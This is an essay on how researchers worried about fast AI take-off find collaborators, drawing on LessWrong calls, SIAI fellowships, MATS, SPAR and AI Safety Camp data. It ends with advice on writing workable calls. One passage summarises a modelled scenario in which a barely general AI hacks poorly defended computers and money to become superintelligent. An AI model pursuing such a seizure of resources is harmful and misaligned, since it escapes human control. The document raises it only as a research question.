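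Measuring progress helps people find out which kind of take-off they are in. If progress turns out to be slow, they will need the measurements less urgently, but governments could still use them to plan for lost jobs or new weapons. Embedded evaluators could also look for ordinary dangers, such as a model that helps criminals break into computers. A limit on the pace of progress would do little harm if companies never reached it.

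The case for a long suspension depends much more on being right about the danger. If the alternative is a superintelligence next year that nobody can control, a suspension is worth it even if people have to give up a great deal. But if alignment research would have kept up anyway, people would give up years of better medicine and cheaper goods for very little extra safety.

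## How researchers look for partners, and what came of it

People who want to study take-off often lack some of the necessary skills. A programmer may not know which questions are open, and a philosopher with a good question may be unable to run the experiment that would answer it. People worried about foom have posted public calls for partners since at least 2009. Training programmes match newcomers with supervisors more systematically, and now receive thousands of applications a year.

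### A call for people who feared foom

One of the bluntest calls for a partner is a LessWrong post titled *Wanted: Foom-scared alignment research partner*. Its author wanted to hear from people who constantly feared foom, disliked high-status discussion of AI risk, had day jobs unrelated to AI and were tired of waiting to die. They needed no credentials, and the author preferred people between 15 and 25 who had never attended a prestigious university. The partners would mainly motivate each other, since the author did not expect to keep working without regular company from people who shared the same beliefs and fear.

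The post didn't name a question to work on, so two people who met through it would have agreed about the danger but still had to choose one. The public replies were friendly but equally general. One commenter recommended a standard AI textbook and a talk with the careers advisers at 80,000 Hours, and another asked for regular updates. Nobody publicly offered to be the partner, though some people evidently got in touch privately.

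About three years later, the author wrote in a follow-up post that the call had led to meeting "some great people", but "we never got much of anywhere". The author had also set up a chat server for discussing ways to prevent an AI disaster. As far as the author knew, its members were among the first to publicly support SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. The author considered the server a failure too, because its members were "not plugged into any network" and nothing came of their early support.

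This is one person's account of one attempt, so it can't establish why the attempt failed. The lack of a network seems to explain the failure of the chat server better than that of the research partnership. People who want to influence a bill have to know somebody involved with it, while two people can run an experiment without contacts if they have a question and the skills to answer it. But contacts would have helped them choose the question and judge the answer.

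The follow-up was another broad request. Its author asked whom to talk to and which organisations to look into, and was open to technical or policy work. The replies included a dispute about whether research into the inner workings of models was succeeding, an exchange about when human-level AI would arrive, and advice that a first government job makes the next one easier to get, but no project to work on.

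### Calls with work attached

In late 2009 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), as MIRI was then called, invited people to become visiting fellows on a rolling basis. Fifteen LessWrong readers had spent the previous summer working together in a big house in Santa Clara, California. The new fellows could write papers on subjects such as take-off speed, work on decision theory, edit a forecasting website or improve the LessWrong wiki. The institute wanted capable people who aspired to rationality and cared about reducing existential risk. Mathematical brilliance, management experience or a legal background was a plus. The institute covered room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but paid no other stipend.

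The organisers had noticed that some very capable people never applied because they doubted they were good enough, so they wrote in the call, "Let us be the one to say 'no'." One organiser reported in the comments that nineteen people had emailed so far.

A software developer from Sweden described spending five weeks of holiday on the 2009 programme, working on a conference website, the forecasting project and several papers. Some of the projects were finished by the end of the stay. The developer later moved to the area for a job, partly to be able to donate and keep taking part. Another participant came back as a volunteer and was helping to write academic papers. Both accounts suggest living and working together turned a vague interest into regular work, but they come from people who liked the programme enough to return, and they don't cover what the other participants produced.

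By 2012 the Singularity Institute was concentrating on younger people. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* gave three reasons: young people are more open to radical ideas, haven't settled into careers, and are better at inventing new mathematics. The institute planned to spend roughly $30,000 on SPARC, a summer programme on rationality for mathematically gifted high-school students, and to send books to promising students and university departments. It also wanted to write up a list of open problems in Friendly AI but would do so only if it found more money, so a student could become interested before the list existed.

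Commenters questioned much of this. One thought unrequested books would make the institute look like cranks. Another asked whether it would turn away the physicist Edward Witten, then 60, and the institute said of course not. A third cited a 1988 review in which mathematicians' output peaked in their late twenties or early thirties, though the average quality of each contribution didn't fall with age, but then remembered newer studies that had found middle-aged scientists to be the most productive. The third reason for targeting the young was therefore weaker than it seemed, though the other two were probably right. SPARC filled its places that year, but the institute gave no figures for how many students later worked on AI risk.

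Benjamin Hoffman's *Lessons learned from modeling AI takeoffs, and a call for collaboration* (2016) offered much more specific work. He had been modelling how one AI project might get far ahead of the rest, and he worried that a barely general AI with good hacking skills could seize poorly defended computers and money, then use them to become superintelligent. He wanted someone to review cybersecurity and assess whether people concerned about AI risk should work in it. Other tasks included searching the literature for considerations his model had missed, rewriting his long paper so more people could follow it, and adding mathematics.

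Hoffman was looking for a partner or a research assistant, and told readers not to assume they couldn't do the work. He thought he could probably arrange funding, but wanted a viable project before looking for it. The post drew no comments on his blog, and there is no known result. He had other priorities at the time, which may have mattered more than how he described the tasks.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in Oxford, had ideas about AI that has little impact on the world or that only answers questions, but he was struggling to express them in a form that machine-learning researchers could criticise. He asked for a co-author who knew machine learning and had preferably presented papers at its conferences. The co-author didn't need to know anything about AI safety, since explaining the ideas to a newcomer was part of the task. Armstrong named two earlier papers, written with researchers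 who had worked at DeepMind, as examples of what he hoped to produce.

Three people volunteered, and all of them could see what the work would involve. One sometimes wrote papers for machine-learning conferences, another was finishing a doctorate in the subject, and the third had a master's degree and two conference papers. Armstrong preferred somebody near Oxford, but none of them was. It isn't known whether he wrote anything with them.

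In the 2025 post *Open call*, a forum user called miller-max sought a partner to bid for a tender from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. The tender would fund a five-month study of the technical conditions for existential risk from AI. This case is unusual because the funding was on offer before the partnership existed. The user had written a thesis on the subject, had already begun a proposal and welcomed sceptics as partners. The outcome isn't known either.

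The most recent call is the Existential Risk Observatory's *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment*, from 2026. The Observatory believes researchers often talk past each other because they imagine different catastrophes. For example, some expect self-improving AI to take over, while others expect people to lose influence gradually. A method or law that would help in one case might be useless in the other. The Observatory is reviewing the literature on such scenarios with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, and then wants to study which kinds of alignment and governance fit each one. It advertised an internship with an 11 May deadline and invited anyone else who could contribute to write in.

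Through the project's website, *Solving the Right Problem*, the team asks experts for a far smaller contribution, which is to check a list of documents and suggest any that are missing. A title and a link are enough. The team set the inclusion criteria in a protocol it registered in advance. Asking for so little is a good way to get ten minutes of help from many busy people, though it won't make any of them research partners. The review has not yet produced a published result.

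### Mentored programmes

The largest organised route for full-time research is MATS, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. For the round that begins in January 2027, the mentors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. Each fellow gets a stipend of $19,200, $24,000 of computing, and free housing and food. Applicants rank the research groups they want to join, mentors rank the applicants, and MATS uses both rankings to match them.

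Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks and can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. About three quarters of fellows continue. The first phase therefore acts as a long trial before MATS and the mentor commit to up to a year of further work.

Most applicants never get that far. A set of analyses of MATS's own application data, with no named author, covers the summer 2026 round. In MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied, 804 reached the stage where mentors reviewed them, and 126 received offers, which is 5.7 per cent. People could apply to several tracks at once, so the rows below overlap:

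| Track | Applied | Received an offer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

The share is the proportion of a track's applicants who received an offer from MATS, so someone who applied to two tracks may count in both. Still, the figures don't support the common assumption that the policy track is the easy one to get into. Mentors also ranked 63 people who were put on the waiting list, 1.5 times as many as received offers, so MATS could evidently have used more places that summer.

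MATS reports that 75 per cent of the people who completed its programme before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In spring 2026 it put the figure at 80 per cent for those who had finished before 2025, out of 527 alumni in all, and said that a tenth had co-founded active AI safety start-ups. The two percentages cover different groups, so they don't show a decline.

They also don't show what difference the programme made. MATS picks about one applicant in eighteen, and people that capable and keen might have entered the field anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants on the waiting list would be more informative, since mentors thought well of them too. If 75 per cent of fellows were in the field a few years later and 60 per cent of those on the waiting list were, the programme's effect would be about 15 percentage points, not 75.

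SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote, and applicants need no research experience. Its spring 2026 round ran for three months and had more than 130 projects. Kairos, which runs SPAR, later counted 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos said that many more of the applications were now low quality, but that the number of good ones had also risen.

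SPAR says that mentors often have more strong applicants than places, so a rejection may mean very little. It suggests that technical applicants prepare by doing independent research, and says that replicating a published paper is a solid start.

SPAR offers supervisors up to $30,000 per project for expenses such as computing, according to its *Apps now open for Spring 2026*, and they don't have to take anyone if no applicant is suitable. Many supervisors later invite participants back for another project or hire them. An experienced researcher who wants a partner will probably do better with SPAR than with a blog post, because many interested people will see the project description and someone else handles the applications.

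Kairos has also changed its mind about how long newcomers take to become useful. It now estimates 5 to 9 months for the most promising people in its programmes, mainly because they feel more urgency to move into direct work. If that is right, some students who start now could contribute even if a take-off begins in 2027. But the estimate covers only Kairos's own best participants, and Kairos published it in a post announcing that it had raised $50 million to train more people.

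AI Safety Camp suits people who have an idea and need a team. A project lead proposes the research, gets help turning it into a plan, and then chooses team members from the applicants. The eleventh camp ran online from January to April 2026. Before it began, the organisers said that $40,000 in donations, plus about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, would pay the two of them to run 25 projects. That is cheap, at around $2,400 per project, or about an eighth of one MATS stipend.

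The drawback of the camp's low cost is that most participants are unpaid. The organisers wanted $300,000 to offer stipends on 40 projects, so that young researchers wouldn't need side jobs. They report that projects at the 2025 camp led to published papers, funded follow-up research and full-time jobs, but don't say how many of each. A third-party listing, the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11*, lists ten new organisations and 43 jobs in AI safety for alumni of all the camps. The ninth camp alone had 159 participants, according to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, so if the listing is complete, most people who attend don't find such a job.

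### Institutes and workshops

A research institute provides colleagues for years instead of months. When Lizka, a researcher at Forethought, wrote about working there, several of her colleagues added their own experiences. One, who had spent a couple of years doing AI governance research alone and in occasional collaborations, said their work had become much better since joining, partly because the questions were more important and partly because looking for the next project took less time and attention. Another described two people at a whiteboard trying to make sense of a confusing issue, and detailed weekly feedback from a manager.

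They wrote while Forethought was hiring, so they had a reason to be positive, but they were also frank about its problems. The researcher who liked the whiteboard sessions missed the quick corrections that come from running experiments, and worried that the institute was "a bit of an echo chamber". Forethought had six researchers at the time, and an institute that small can't hire many of the thousands who apply to the training programmes.

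Workshops and conferences mostly help people who already have results to discuss. Researchers who presented papers at the ICLR workshop on self-improving AI, for example, might have found co-authors there. Other meetings are by invitation. In *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology announced an $875,000 grant to bring together experts from industry, universities and government to work on ways to govern and control self-improving systems. An expert on export controls might meet an AI engineer this way, but such meetings are of little use to people the participants haven't heard of.

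### What a workable call specifies

These cases are too few, and too many of their outcomes are unknown, to prove what makes a partnership work. The advice that follows is mostly inference, except on trial projects, for which MATS has some data.

A call should start with a question that somebody could answer, or clearly fail to answer, within a few months. The people who wanted a partner to share their fear and the people in the Santa Clara house had similar worries, but only the Santa Clara group had a list of things to finish. All three training programmes also ask applicants to join a project or a research group with an agenda. Hoffman's call shows that specific tasks aren't enough if nobody with the right skills sees them or has time for them.

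Partners should be good at different things. Armstrong had ideas and needed somebody who could formalise them. Hoffman spent a very long time deriving the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) is 1. An economist would have recognised the equation at once. Two people who fear foom and lack technical training can comfort each other, but neither can supply the skills the other is missing. AI agents can now do most of the engineering in many projects for a few dollars an hour, so a partner who can tell whether a result is meaningful may be more useful than a second programmer.

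The best evidence for trial projects is how badly applications predict performance. MATS (2026) compared what fellows had put in their applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. Suppose a mentor compares two fellows and guesses that the one with the stronger application will do better. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance that the guess is right is

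½ + arcsin(√R²)/π,

where R² is the share of variation explained. That gives about 59, 70 and 67 per cent for the three cohorts. Tossing a coin would be right half the time.

Scores on a standard coding test were even less useful. Applicants who did well on it were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, scores were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings. Part of the reason may be that nearly everyone admitted had a decent score, so the scores varied little. A test may still be a sensible way to turn down people who can't program at all. Two prospective partners might find out whether they work well together by spending a fortnight on a small piece of the real problem, but they won't find out from a test.

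Feedback has to come from outside the pair. Two people who have talked only to each other for six months may have been solving a problem that somebody else solved in 2015, or one that doesn't matter. Even without an institute, one experienced person who agrees beforehand to read a two-page summary every month would catch many such mistakes, and could introduce the pair to others if the work is good. The person who wrote the foom-scared post never found that connection.

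Funding can be modest, but its timing can be a problem. Hoffman wanted a project before he looked for money, while a good collaborator may need money before agreeing to a project. A two-week trial helps here as well, because it gives a funder some work to judge. AI Safety Camp's organisers describe stipends as a "commitment device", which is probably right, since people are more likely to abandon unpaid work when their paid work gets busy.

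An invented example shows how a call could meet all these conditions. Whitfill and Wu's study of whether researchers and computing power can substitute for each other assumed that companies always used a third as much compute for research as for training. A call could propose testing how much the results change if that ratio varies from year to year. One partner would know econometrics and the other would know how AI companies spend their money. They would start with a two-week trial, trying to reproduce the published estimates from the 27 original observations. If they succeeded and still got on, a small grant would pay for two more months, and a researcher who had published on the question would have promised to read the draft. The partners could do this work equally well whether or not they believed in foom.

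### Fear as a way to recruit

A call for frightened people will reach some who are in serious distress, which can make it harder for them to think clearly about what they fear. In 2009 an SIAI organiser told would-be recruits that they needed an unusual ability to weigh evidence fairly "despite the presence of strong emotions", and warned that people who reason badly can make things worse by acting on abstract conclusions. A partner chosen for having the same fear is also a poor check on it. If two people both dread a take-off in 2027, each is likely to be too lenient with the other's evidence for that date.

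Experienced researchers have this problem too. One Forethought researcher worried that people who focus intensely on impact can end up "trying to meet their own psychological needs" instead of facing reality. Colleagues there disagreed and thought the greater danger was spending time on interesting work that makes no difference.

Company helps people keep going. The SIAI volunteer who returned to write papers had found talking to people immersed in the subject far more motivating than following it online. Frightened people can still do careful work, so it makes sense to let them apply without making fear a qualification. The Swedish developer thought applicants needed strong motivation but didn't have to agree with the institute's beliefs, and Armstrong's co-author didn't need to hold any view of AI risk at all. A project with a clear end may also be easier on an anxious person. None of this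 replaces help from friends or a doctor for someone whose fear is making it hard to live normally, and a research partner shouldn't be expected to provide that help.

### Outsiders and insiders

Many outsiders believe that the field is closed to them. Commenters on the SIAI call complained about an older document on what it would take to program a Friendly AI, and one of them summed it up as "only the cool kids can play with us". Yudkowsky answered that it described the final programming team, not everybody the institute could use. The document had already put off several people, including one who had since changed their mind and applied that day.

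MATS's data give the complaint some support. References from people at AI safety organisations helped applicants more than any other kind, but they were only modestly related to how well mentors later rated the applicants, and they mostly repeated what the rest of the application showed. Applicants also had to rank various AI risks. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 15.1 per cent of the fifth of applicants whose answers were closest to a reference ordering, and 3.8 per cent of the furthest fifth. Closeness to that ordering may reflect knowledge of the subject, agreement with insiders, or both.

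Taking part in many earlier programmes hardly mattered, though. When a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked is compared with a randomly chosen one whom they didn't, the ranked applicant had the longer record of involvement only about 52 or 53 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. This suggests that outsiders needn't complete other programmes before they apply. MATS also encourages rejected applicants to try again and says it routinely accepts people who have applied several times.

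The strongest filter may operate before anyone applies. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, people who hadn't been to college made up no more than 2 per cent of applicants in any of five rounds, even as applications grew from 878 to 2,210 over the last four. SIAI's plea for people to apply and let the institute do the rejecting would still be useful advice. A call for partners could go further by asking for a sample of work and ignoring everything else.

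Insiders would benefit from letting more people in, because members of a small group who share assumptions will miss the same things. Several Forethought researchers wanted to hire people who disagreed with them. One of them didn't want colleagues who start from completely different assumptions about AI, because he or she expected daily work with them to be frustrating, and suggested inviting such people for a week of argument instead. This seems a fair compromise for a team of six, but less so for a whole field.

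### Recruits who speed up AI

Somebody who learns machine learning to make AI safer can also use it to make AI more capable, and the companies building the most powerful systems pay well. MATS's figure of 75 per cent doesn't separate alumni at those companies from alumni elsewhere. The follow-up to the foom-scared post raised this risk, and described technical work as low in risk only for somebody who "knows exactly what they are doing" and doesn't spend an employer's money on capabilities.

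A recruit who leaves alignment to work on making AI more capable does less harm if many people already do that work. Suppose 500 people work on alignment for a fast take-off and 50,000 work on making AI more capable, and suppose that doubling the second group would do as much harm as doubling the first would do good. One more person adds 0.2 per cent to the first group but only 0.002 per cent to the second, so a hundred recruits who left would cancel out one who stayed. On these numbers, a training programme would be worth running even if most of its graduates left for ordinary AI jobs.

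The numbers look much worse if a small elite drives most of the progress. If only 1,000 people matter for capabilities, a recruit who becomes one of them adds 0.1 per cent, and two such recruits are enough to cancel out one alignment researcher. Graduates of a programme that takes one applicant in eighteen are the sort of people who might join such an elite. A researcher who stays in alignment can also speed up AI by accident, since a method that makes models more obedient makes them easier to sell.

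Partners can reduce the risk through their choice of project. SIAI restricted its fellows' theoretical work to "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", and mapping out threat models or checking an economic estimate does little to help companies train a better model. Partners whose work could help companies need to agree on what to publish before they have results. According to the follow-up post, the best technical work would require somebody who could resist sharing exciting intermediate results on social media, and the post rated the difficulty of that as "impossible". Resisting is probably easier for two people who have promised each other in advance and can ask somebody outside the project when they are unsure.
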